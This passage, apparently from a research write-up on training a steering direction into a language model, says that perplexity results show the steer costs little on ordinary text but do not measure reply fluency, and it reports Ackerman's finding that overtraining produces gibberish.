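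The perplexity result shows that training can embed a steer without making a model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. It doesn't measure the fluency of the tuned model's own replies. The second loss covered only a one-letter answer, so it didn't train the model to write connected prose. Ackerman found that pushing the training too far still produced gibberish, as too strong a vector does.
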